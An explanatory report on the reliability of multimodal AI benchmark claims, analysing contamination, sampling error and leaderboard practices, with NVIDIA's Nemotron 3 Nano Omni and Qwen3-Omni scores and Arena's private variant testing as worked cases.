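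The method also requires questions that depend on the image, because changing the picture tests nothing if the text gives away the answer. Only 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 questions and fewer than 500 of MMStar's 1,500 passed the checks. Neither this study nor the one by Song and colleagues tested audio or video, so we can infer little from their error rates about VoiceBench, WorldSense or Daily-Omni.

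Another way to check for leaked questions is to compare a model's scores on the published questions and on new ones from similar sources. The main problem is that the new questions may be harder or easier, as with the public and private images of OCRBench v2. Models trained before the benchmark was published can help to estimate this difference. Suppose they fall from 78% on the old questions to 74% on the new ones, while a newer model falls from 80% to 70%. About six points of the newer model's drop then need another explanation, such as contamination or training on similar data.

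### Error rates and false alarms

The best recent figures on detection errors come from tests on text models. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes a method that uses only a model's replies to detect whether it saw a dataset in training. In tests on 11 models, the method detected 116 of 129 seen datasets (90%) and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones (5%). At a similar false-alarm rate, earlier methods that use only the replies detected at most 51 of the seen datasets.

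Even with these error rates, a flagged model-dataset pair may be clean. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pairs are contaminated. The method would correctly flag about 90 of them but also about 45 of the 900 clean ones, so a third of the flagged pairs would be clean.

Even if a check finds no contamination, the next version of the same model may have trained on the test. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), all detection methods can find past contamination, but none can certify that a test will stay clean.

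### Private, refreshed and filtered tests

A private test set makes memorisation much harder, but it doesn't remove clues from the questions. For example, a model trained on ReXVQA's public questions can learn patterns that its private ones share. Secrecy also makes such clues harder for outsiders to find, so it would help if the maintainers published blind scores for their private questions. To test a closed model, the maintainers have to send the questions to its provider, which could keep them. An agreement not to store or train on the questions reduces this risk, but outsiders can't easily verify that the provider complies.

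Benchmark makers can also replace old questions regularly, as in the multimodal benchmark *MMBench-Live*. Evidence from fact-checking suggests that fresh questions reduce contamination but don't eliminate it. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) compared claims from late 2025 with an older, fixed test. All six models showed less contamination on the newer claims, but for every model some of these claims were still at risk of it. A recent item can repeat older material, just as a new video can show a famous event.

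Hu and colleagues therefore used two checks for their own benchmark. They accepted only videos uploaded after January 2025, then rejected any whose full content Gemini 3.1 Pro could describe from three random frames. They acknowledge that neither check proves whether a video was in the training data, and the second may also remove predictable videos that no model has seen.

Refreshing a test makes scores harder to compare over time. If a new edition is harder, a better model may score lower on it than its predecessor did on the old one. Maintainers have to rerun older models on each edition or keep some questions unchanged, and the unchanged questions can leak.

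Filtering keeps an existing benchmark but removes questions that models can answer without the evidence. Asadi and colleagues asked three models every question without images and removed all questions that at least one of them got right. The table shows each model's score before and after filtering:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
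| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical images) | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

After filtering, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro change places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues see this as a sign that the original rankings partly reflected answers that did not depend on the images. But the new order is uncertain, because the models are only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM.

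The filter also removes many sound questions. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right on 58% of the questions. With five options, as in MicroVQA, the figure is 49%. GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected by chance, probably because it was one of the filtering models. Such a score does not measure the model's visual ability. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models that took no part in the filtering.

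A filter that removes a question only after several correct blind answers would lose fewer questions to lucky guesses. With four options, three independent random guesses are all correct on only 1.6% of questions. Testers would have to shuffle the options between attempts, because a model that always chooses the same letter could otherwise be right every time by luck.

Filtering can also change what a benchmark measures. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) describes versions of several omni-modal benchmarks that leave out questions a model could answer from the picture alone. Only 318 of OmniVideoBench's 1,000 questions remain. Brown and colleagues used handwritten rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench, including 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. This did make vision more important. After training on similar questions, LLaVA-Video-7B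 scored 16.7 points higher with the video than without it on the filtered set, compared with 12.4 points higher on both the full set and a set with the same number of questions removed at random. Because filtering had changed the mix of questions, Brown and colleagues released the filtered set as a separate test instead of a replacement for VSI-Bench.

Publishing a blind score beside the ordinary score avoids these losses. It keeps all the questions and needs only one extra run, which takes less compute because it leaves out the images or video. Readers can then see when a model could get much of a high score from the text alone.

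## Sampling error and averages in one model's claim to lead five benchmarks

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have written. A different selection of similar questions would slightly raise or lower every model's score, and two models with close scores might change places. This would happen even with identical settings, correct grading and no leaked questions.

NVIDIA's publicity makes stronger claims for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni than its technical report does. The report, dated 27 April 2026, places the model "at or near the top" of the five leaderboards. NVIDIA's developer blog credits it with "best-in-class accuracy" on MMLongBench-Doc and OCRBench v2 and describes it as leading in video and audio. A forum post, *Introducing Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, uses "best-in-class" for all five except OCRBench v2, and the launch announcement describes the model as "topping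 six leaderboards". The technical report's claim is the weakest because a model can be near the top with several rivals ahead of it.

The main rival in NVIDIA's tables is Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. Both models are open, meaning that anyone can download their weights, and both have about 30 billion parameters, of which they use about three billion for each token. These are the scores that NVIDIA published, with its own model in reasoning mode:

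| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 57.5 | 49.5 | 8.0 |
| WorldSense | 55.4 | 54.0 | 1.4 |
| VoiceBench | 89.4 | 88.8 | 0.6 |
| Daily-Omni | 74.1 | 73.6 | 0.5 |
| OCRBench v2, English | 67.0 | – | – |

On OCRBench v2, NVIDIA compares the model only with its own predecessor, so there is no lead over a rival to examine.

### The standard error of a score

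Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the sample and its score on the whole set. If every answer is either right or wrong, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. For NVIDIA's model on Daily-Omni, *p* is 0.741 and *n* is 1,197, so the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from 71.6 to 76.6. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

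A difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because chance affects both. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²).

On Daily-Omni, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is 1.8 points. NVIDIA's lead is 0.5 points, or six questions, with a 95% confidence interval of −3.0 to 4.0 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least 0.5 points in more than three-quarters of such comparisons.

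On WorldSense, which has 3,172 questions, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, so the 1.4-point lead is only slightly larger than one standard error. The 8.0-point lead on MMLongBench-Doc is 3.7 standard errors. By this formula, chance would produce a gap that large between equally good models less than once in a thousand comparisons. The formula slightly overstates the error for this benchmark because some answers earn partial credit.

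For a buyer who wants to know how a model will do on other videos, the standard error is a useful minimum for the uncertainty. It is only a minimum because benchmark makers don't choose questions at random. They pick lively videos, discard easy questions and stop when the budget runs out, so the standard error can't show how well a score applies to a different kind of video. It also means little to someone who cares only about these 1,197 questions, on which NVIDIA's model did give six more correct answers.

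Repeating a test doesn't remove this uncertainty. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts:

SE² = (variance between questions + average variance of the replies / *K*) / *n*,

where *K* is the number of times the model answers each question. More runs reduce only the second part. If the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, unlimited repetition would reduce the standard error by 42% at most. NVIDIA's three-run averages on Daily-Omni barely changed between 128 and 256 frames, but every run used the same questions.

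### Comparing answers question by question

The calculation above ignores something helpful. Two models often find the same questions hard, so a difficult selection lowers both scores and changes the gap between them less. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the models' answers to each question. Let *b* be the share of questions that only the first model answers correctly and *c* the share that only the second does. The lead is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is

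SE(paired) = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*).

Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect which model leads. If the two models disagree in this way on 240 Daily-Omni questions, with NVIDIA's model right on 123 and Qwen3-Omni on 117, the standard error is 1.3 points instead of 1.8, which is still far more than the lead. A six-question lead would exceed 1.96 standard errors only if the models disagreed on nine questions or fewer, which is hardly plausible for two separately trained models that each get more than 300 questions wrong.

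The same calculation can use the correlation *r* between the models' scores on individual questions:

SE(paired) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2*r* × SE(A) × SE(B)).

With a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error by 29%. The WorldSense lead would then be about 1.6 standard errors, and it would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 only if the correlation were above about 0.67. Calculating the actual correlation requires both models' answers, not just their published averages.

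Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, a test needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ²

questions, where *V* is the variance of the score differences on single questions. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of three points takes about 970 questions, so Daily-Omni and MMLongBench-Doc are large enough for gaps of roughly that size. Detecting a true difference of 0.5 points on Daily-Omni would take about 60,000 questions if the correlation were 0.5.

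### Several questions about one video or document

All the formulas so far assume that the questions are independent, but several questions often share a source. If a model misreads the main chart in a report, it may get three questions wrong for the same reason. Those three questions provide less information than three questions about separate reports.

Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations between questions in the same group. If every group has *m* questions and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the general formula reduces to

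SE(clustered) = SE × √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The adjustment for clustering can be large. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, it tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which repeats each maths problem in ten languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, it raised the standard error by 10%.

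Daily-Omni has 1.75 questions per video on average, WorldSense has 1.9, and MMLongBench-Doc has eight per document. Nobody has published ρ for these benchmarks. The table uses the value from MGSM as an illustration, together with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models:

| Benchmark | Lead | SE, independent scores | SE, paired | SE, paired and clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
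| WorldSense | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 8.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Clustering matters much more for documents than for videos, but the lead on MMLongBench-Doc is still about three standard errors. The lead could be less certain if whole documents favour one model. For example, a long report might exceed the other model's input limit, causing that model to fail every question about the report.

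These formulas are decades old, but developers rarely use them. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for paired and clustered comparisons, criticises the habit of publishing scores without error bars. Published error bars can also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

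Leaderboards raise a further problem because they compare many models at once. Zhou and colleagues tested 24 models on Daily-Omni, which makes 276 pairs. If all 24 were equally good, about 14 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and clustered formulas to more than two models. It starts with analysis of variance, which tests whether the models differ at all.

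### The subsampling study of Daily-Omni

Zhou and colleagues examined how stable scores are on their benchmark, Daily-Omni. They drew random subsets of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the videos, 200 times for each size, and recalculated the models' accuracy on the questions about those videos. With 80% of the videos, or about 958 questions, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was within 1.1 to 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3-Omni. They concluded that the benchmark gives sufficiently stable results.

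Drawing whole videos was a good choice, because it keeps related questions together. But the team drew them without replacement, so no video could appear twice in a subset. Any two subsets with 80% of the videos then share at least three-quarters of their videos, and their scores are bound to be similar. If *f* is the share of the benchmark in each subset, the typical variation between subsets is

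SE(full benchmark) × √((1 − *f*)/*f*).

When each subset contains 80% of the benchmark, the spread of scores across subsets is only half the standard error of the full benchmark. At 100% the spread is zero, even for a ten-question test, because every subset is the complete benchmark. The shrinking range is therefore a poor guide to how much scores would change with new videos.

By this formula, the 5th and 95th percentiles should each be about 1.1 points from the median for a model that scores around 73%. This fits the published range of 1.1 to 1.2 points if that range is the distance on each side. For a new set of 1,197 questions, the distance would be about 2.1 points.

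The study would give the right answer if it used subsets of exactly half the videos, because the variation in scores would then equal the standard error of the full benchmark. Another option is the bootstrap, which draws 684 videos with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. With either method, testing NVIDIA's lead would also require calculating the difference between two models on each sample.

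### One part out of nine in VoiceBench

VoiceBench raises a different problem, because its overall score is the average of nine parts with equal weight. NVIDIA published the scores for each part:

| Part | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 88.7 | 80.6 | +8.1 |
| AdvBench | 100.0 | 97.2 | +2.8 |
| BBH | 91.1 | 88.9 | +2.2 |
| WildVoice | 91.7 | 90.5 | +1.2 |
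| CommonEval | 91.3 | 90.5 | +0.8 |
| MMSU | 82.3 | 83.0 | −0.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 93.0 | 94.3 | −1.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 95.0 | 96.4 | −1.4 |
| SD-QA | 71.4 | 78.1 | −6.7 |
| Average | 89.4 | 88.8 | +0.6 |

Removing IFEval, the instruction-following part, reverses the order, and Qwen3-Omni leads 89.9 to 89.5. IFEval is the only part whose removal has this effect. Removing SD-QA, a set of short factual questions, increases NVIDIA's lead to 1.5 points.

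Dropping IFEval after seeing the results would be unjustified, since following instructions is a useful ability for an assistant. But the benchmark could have used different parts or weights. On the seven parts of the first version, NVIDIA's model would lead by only 0.2 points. Weighting the parts equally also gives each of IFEval's 345 requests about nine times the influence of each of MMSU's 3,074. If every request in the extended version's eight parts counted equally, Qwen3-Omni would lead by 86.7 to 86.6.

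Chance adds to the uncertainty. The standard error of an average of nine parts is

SE(average) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE₉²) / 9.

Sampling error in the six parts that don't use 1-to-5 marks is enough to give the difference between the two models a standard error of about 0.5 points, if one treats the scores as simple shares of correct answers and ignores the pairing of the two models' answers. The overall lead of 0.6 points is therefore only about one standard error.

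The two largest differences, which the average hides, are more reliable than the overall lead. By the same method, NVIDIA's lead on IFEval is about three standard errors, and Qwen3-Omni's lead on SD-QA is about 2.6. These results give some reason to prefer NVIDIA's model for keeping to a format and Qwen3-Omni for getting facts right.

### Where the rival scores came from

NVIDIA doesn't state which of the rival scores it measured itself, but most of them match figures published elsewhere. All nine of Qwen3-Omni's VoiceBench scores are identical to those in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which presents Alibaba's own tests. The same report lists the WorldSense score of 54.0 for the version without reasoning. NVIDIA claims to outperform Qwen3-Omni on both audio-visual benchmarks with reasoning on and off, but its table has no WorldSense score for Qwen3-Omni with reasoning.

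NVIDIA's Daily-Omni figures for Qwen3-Omni match what Zhou and colleagues measured, 71.85 without reasoning and 73.60 with it. But Alibaba reported 75.8 for the same reasoning model. With that score, Qwen3-Omni would lead NVIDIA's model by 1.7 points instead of trailing by 0.5. Using the benchmark makers' result is defensible because they have no obvious stake in either model, while Alibaba had an interest in finding settings that suited its own. However, NVIDIA had the same interest when it tested its model.

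If Alibaba and Zhou's team used the same questions, sampling error can't explain the 2.2-point gap between their results. The likelier causes are the settings, the software and randomness in the replies. Something similar happened within Alibaba. Its scores for Qwen3.5-Omni Plus, a closed model, changed between *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) in April and *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) in September:

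| Benchmark | April | September | Change | NVIDIA's lead over Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 84.6 | 85.1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| WorldSense | 62.8 | 63.9 | +1.1 | 1.4 |
| VoiceBench | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Alibaba may have updated the model in the meantime, but the company's scores under the same model name changed by nearly as much as NVIDIA's leads on two of these benchmarks.

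Qwen3-Omni's score of 49.5 on MMLongBench-Doc is harder to trace. Alibaba's report on the model does not include this benchmark, so NVIDIA may have run it. If so, NVIDIA probably used the same harness for both models, but it doesn't give the number of pages, the image resolution or the reasoning mode for Qwen3-Omni. NVIDIA's own model gained 11.4 points from reasoning on this benchmark, so the mode could change Qwen3-Omni's score by as much as the lead.

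Two things suggest that the lead on documents is real. First, NVIDIA doesn't seem to have chosen weak scores for its rival. For the image and video tests in its main table, it generally used the higher score when Alibaba had published results both with and without reasoning. For example, it used the reasoning result for the exam questions in MMMU and the non-reasoning result for Video-MME. Second, Alibaba acknowledges that Qwen3-Omni does poorly on long videos because of its limited context length, which could also hurt it on long documents.

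### Open, closed and larger rivals

A model can lead one group of models and be far behind another. NVIDIA's tables include Qwen3.5-Omni Flash, which NVIDIA marks as closed. It scores 81.8 on Daily-Omni, 7.7 points (about 4.6 standard errors) above NVIDIA's model in reasoning mode. In its text on the audio-visual results, however, NVIDIA mentions only the comparison with Qwen3-Omni.

The next table adds models from other sources. Hong and colleagues tested video-SALMONN 2+ on WorldSense. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) introduces a smaller open model and was published in the same month as NVIDIA's report. That model's scores in the table come from a comparison in *TLive-Omni* (2026). Alibaba reported the closed models' scores in April.

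| Model | Weights | MMLongBench-Doc | VoiceBench | WorldSense | Daily-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Open, 30 billion | 57.5 | 89.4 | 55.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Open, 30 billion | 49.5 | 88.8 | 54.0 | 73.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Open, 9 billion | – | – | 55.7 | 80.2 |
| video-SALMONN 2+ | Open, 72 billion | – | – | 56.5 | – |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | Closed | 53.6 | 87.8 | 57.9 | 81.8 |
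| Qwen3.5-Omni Plus | Closed | 57.5 | 93.1 | 62.8 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | – | 88.9 | 65.5 | 82.7 |

NVIDIA's figures for Flash match Alibaba's almost exactly, but Alibaba's tables also list the stronger Plus, which NVIDIA leaves out. That is understandable if NVIDIA wanted to compare its model with lighter ones, but it means that no rival is ahead of NVIDIA's model on MMLongBench-Doc or VoiceBench in NVIDIA's tables. With Plus included, NVIDIA's model would tie for first on MMLongBench-Doc and be 3.7 points behind on VoiceBench.

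On WorldSense, the best closed models are about ten points ahead. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached 65.1 in the tests by Hong and colleagues. The differences among open models are small enough to be due to chance, so "near the top" is a fair description within that group. On Daily-Omni, the description isn't fair even among open models. MiniCPM-o 4.5 scores 6.1 points higher, a gap of more than three standard errors, with less than a third as many total parameters.

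Any claim about the best open model also needs a date and a size limit. By August, *TLive-Omni* had reported 80.5 on Daily-Omni and 56.0 on WorldSense for an open model with nine billion parameters. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026), from November, tested several open omni-modal models, including one with 816 billion. Closed models have improved too. The top scores in *Qwen3.8-Omni*'s September comparison were 85.1 on Daily-Omni, 69.6 on WorldSense and 92.9 on VoiceBench.

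### What the claim gets right

The result on long documents best supports NVIDIA's claim. The model leads Qwen3-Omni by too much to dismiss as sampling error, and it matches the closed Qwen3.5-Omni Plus. It also improved on its predecessor by 19.5 points in reasoning mode, a comparison that doesn't depend on another company's tests.

The claim is also literally true of some public leaderboards. NVIDIA's model is first in the VoiceBench and Daily-Omni tables and second on the private English questions of OCRBench v2. On WorldSense, it is near the top only if closed models are excluded. The launch announcement's claim of "topping six leaderboards" is much harder to defend, since another model is first even in the private OCRBench v2 table.

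For many buyers, a tie with Qwen3-Omni would be good enough if NVIDIA's model is faster. NVIDIA reports that its model generates text 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as Qwen3-Omni for a single user on the same type of chip. That test compared a four-bit version of NVIDIA's model with an eight-bit version of Qwen3-Omni, so the lower precision may account for part of the gain. The accuracy scores in NVIDIA's main tables come from the slower 16-bit version, so they don't apply exactly to the four-bit version.

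## Who runs the leaderboards and what they leave out

A model can rank first in one public table and be missing from the next because different people decide what each table contains. Some benchmark authors keep a leaderboard for their own test, and developers publish comparisons when they release a model. Aggregator sites copy scores from both. In voting arenas, people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, without a fixed set of questions.

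| Kind of table | Who runs the models | Who decides what enters | Checks | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' board | The authors, or developers with their help | The authors, usually at a developer's request | Same questions; settings may differ | The authors, through recognition |
| Developer's report | The developer, who often copies rivals' scores | The developer | Usually none from outside | The developer, through publicity and sales |
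| Collecting site | Others; the site copies their scores | The site and its users | At best, a label for each score's origin | The site, through visitors |
| Voting arena | The arena | The arena, at a provider's request | Filters against suspicious votes | The arena and the providers it serves |

### Boards kept by a benchmark's authors

The official *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard* listed 19 models in August 2026. Developers submit models by e-mail, and the maintainers help evaluate them. The maintainers vouch for the results of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but the table has no column for who ran the other models or with what settings, so readers can't tell who measured the top score of 61.9.

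The maintainers of OCRBench v2 aim to update their board every quarter, but six months passed between the editions of September 2025 and March 2026. The March edition combines newly tested models with the best of the older ones, so a model's rank depends partly on which older models were kept. MiniCPM-o 4.5 is 17th in English with 44.9 points, but it would be 29th if the March edition had included twelve higher-scoring models from the September edition.

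This board doesn't show who ran each model either. It lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni at 65.8 on the private English questions, the same score NVIDIA reports with reasoning off. That may be a coincidence, or one side may have used the other's figure.

### Developers' tables and missing scores

A developer that tests its own model chooses the benchmarks, the competing models and the settings. When Alibaba released Qwen3-VL, it said one version matched or exceeded Gemini 2.5 Pro on major tests of visual perception. The software developer Simon Willison called these "bold claims" in *Qwen3-VL* and noted that the supporting benchmarks were self-reported.

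Accurate scores can still mislead when a developer publishes only some of them. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten by chance. A developer who publishes only the ten where its model leads will make that model look better than the other.

A result left out of a comparison isn't always unfavorable to the company that left it out. NVIDIA's comparison on OCRBench v2 omits Qwen3-Omni, which scores 61.3 on the official board's private English questions. That is 4.5 points behind NVIDIA's model, although Qwen3-Omni is one point ahead in Chinese.

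Missing scores are common for the leading models of late 2026, though Alibaba reported VoiceBench, WorldSense and Daily-Omni scores for its own omni-modal model in September. The scores for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on these tests, compared in the previous section, also come from Alibaba, which has little reason to look for a rival's best settings. The official OCRBench v2 and MMLongBench-Doc boards have no scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon, because the editions described above date from before these models reached the public rankings in September.

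The voting platform Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is more up to date. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 joined its boards for questions about images and documents in September 2026. By late October, Gemini 4 Argon had joined only the boards for text, code and agents. Between March and October, the log records five new Gemini models on the text board and none on the image board. A gap across five models is more likely to come from a decision by Google or Arena than from one disappointing result.

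A score can be missing because the model doesn't accept audio, because nobody requested a test, because the developer thinks the benchmark is outdated or because the result was poor. A poor result becomes a more plausible explanation if the developer reported the benchmark for the previous model and dropped it while keeping similar ones. Even then, the missing score is a reason to run the test, but it can't be used to estimate the result.

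### Collecting sites

In May 2026, LLM Stats named Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B as the leader on OCRBench v2 with 57.8%. It was the only model in the table, and the site listed its score as self-reported. OCRBench v2's own leaderboard had ranked 60 models in September 2025.

By June, LLM Stats listed 12 models on a separate page for the benchmark's English questions. Because the results were split between two pages, the first table made it look as if fewer had been published. A reader who concluded from that table that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was the best model at reading text would have mistaken missing models for weaker ones.

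Another site that collects scores called MMLongBench-Doc nearly saturated because its top four scores, around 62%, were close together. A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the maximum attainable that it can no longer distinguish between them. A score of 62% is 38 points below 100%, and the wrong reference answers that Zhang found would lower the maximum by only about four points.

A simpler explanation for the close scores at the top is that the four models have similar ability. With 1,082 questions, a score of 62% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so four such models will usually finish close together. Their developers may also have used similar methods. If either explanation is right, a better model might still score 80%. The human experts' score of 65.8% would be stronger evidence of saturation, but it comes from a small part of the benchmark.

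Sites that collect scores can also mix results from different question sets. Codesota's *OCRBench v2* page ranks models on the private Chinese questions, taking most of the leading entries from the official board. It places Qwen2.5-VL-72B fourth with 63.7, citing Codesota's own database. Neither the September nor the March edition of the official board includes this model, so the score may come from the public questions. A model's scores on the public and private questions can differ by more than ten points.

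On another page, Codesota labels scores as verified, unverified, or from a paper, a vendor or the community. These labels help readers judge a source, but they would also need to include the question set and settings for readers to compare two scores.

### Private testing in a voting arena

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A user enters a prompt, receives replies from two anonymous models and votes for one. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ and assumes that

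P(A beats B) = θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B).

The score is 1,000 + 400 × log₁₀ θ. If one model leads another by 50 points, voters should prefer it in about 57% of decisive votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of these comparisons. It found that providers could test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants on the main board in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the image board. Google tested ten on the main board. The researchers identified most variants by asking the models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong.

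The team then tried the practice themselves. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, an image model from the AI company Cohere, without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

Private tests also give providers prompts from real users. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate against a fixed rival on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. This suggests that the model learned what suits Arena's prompts. But ArenaHard has only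 500 prompts and uses a judge model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training would have changed human votes.

Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this, and much of their evidence doesn't depend on trusting them.

Arena replied that any provider could test several variants, capacity permitting, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* did describe anonymous tests of such models, but Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future version that providers may test multiple variants. This supports the complaint that smaller laboratories might not have known they could do this.

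The platform also pointed out, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. Based on the published intervals, the 17-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors. But the overlap doesn't refute Singh and colleagues, who argued that chance alone can lift a model past several competitors if its developer may choose between two results.

### Why the best of many equal variants looks better

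Suppose a provider submits several identical copies of a model with a true score of 1,200. Each copy receives *n* votes against opponents of equal strength. According to Singh and colleagues, the standard error of its score is then about

SE = 347 / √*n*,

or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. A simple simulation adds a random error of this size to each copy's score, keeps the highest result and repeats the process thousands of times. No copy is better than another, yet the average published score rises with the number of copies.

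The table gives the averages that such a simulation approaches. The last two columns are for variants whose true strengths differ with a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value that Singh and colleagues use.

| Variants tested | Equal variants: gain from luck | Different variants: real gain | Different variants: gain from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 1.1 |
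| 10 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 3.0 |
| 27 | 12.7 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 42.9 | 4.3 |

Arena estimates the boost from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each at about 11 points. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for 50 equal variants, but their approximate formula overestimates the boost for so few variants.

Their more striking estimate is a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants that differ in quality. Arena objects that the team itself chose how much the variants differ. The last two columns also suggest that when variants really differ, most of the gain is real, because the provider has found the one that voters prefer, so calling all of it inflation is misleading. The provider still has an unfair advantage over a laboratory that submits one model, and the variant that voters like best may not be the best for other work.

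The part of a model's score that is due to luck also shrinks if the model receives new votes after its release. If the original 3,000 votes still count, another 2,000 reduce it to three-fifths of its original size, from 14.3 points to 8.6 for 50 equal variants.

On a fixed benchmark, there are no new votes to correct a lucky result. But variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so their scores vary less independently. If the scores of equal variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from choosing the best is

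gain = SE × √(1 − ρ) × *e*,

where *e* is the average maximum of as many standard normal random numbers as there are variants. For 27 variants, *e* is 2.0. With Daily-Omni's standard error of 1.3 points, the gain is 0.8 points if ρ is 0.90 and 1.9 points if ρ is 0.46. Both exceed NVIDIA's half-point lead over Qwen3-Omni on that benchmark, although there is no evidence that NVIDIA chose its model this way.

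Outsiders don't know how many hidden variants there are or how correlated they are. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many there could be before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. That number depends on how similar the variants are, so the result is a curve. A lead might remain significant with 17 hidden variants if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56, but not with 27.

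The two correlations in the Daily-Omni example come from tests of one family of text models. The correlation is 0.90 when all the questions are pooled, but 0.46 for the average of two benchmark scores, which is what a leaderboard would rank. The smaller benchmark has 9% of the questions but accounts for about 91% of the variation in that average. VoiceBench also gives small and large parts equal weight, so pooling its questions could make variants seem more alike than they are by overall score.

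Hidden selection among model variants is often a secondary problem. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads of one model over the next-ranked model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks text models. Even assuming there were no hidden variants, 391 of the leads weren't statistically significant. One of the other three would also no longer be significant if the developer had chosen the model from three or more variants.

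*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes a way to correct every leaderboard position for chance. The method repeatedly draws smaller samples of the tasks, ranks the models again and estimates how much each position benefits from chance. It also gives a range of plausible ranks, which would show readers when the results don't reliably distinguish first place from fifth.

### Arena's new rules and its image and video boards

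Arena had already changed its rules once, in April 2025, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons voters had judged and added the publicly available version of Llama 4 to the leaderboard.

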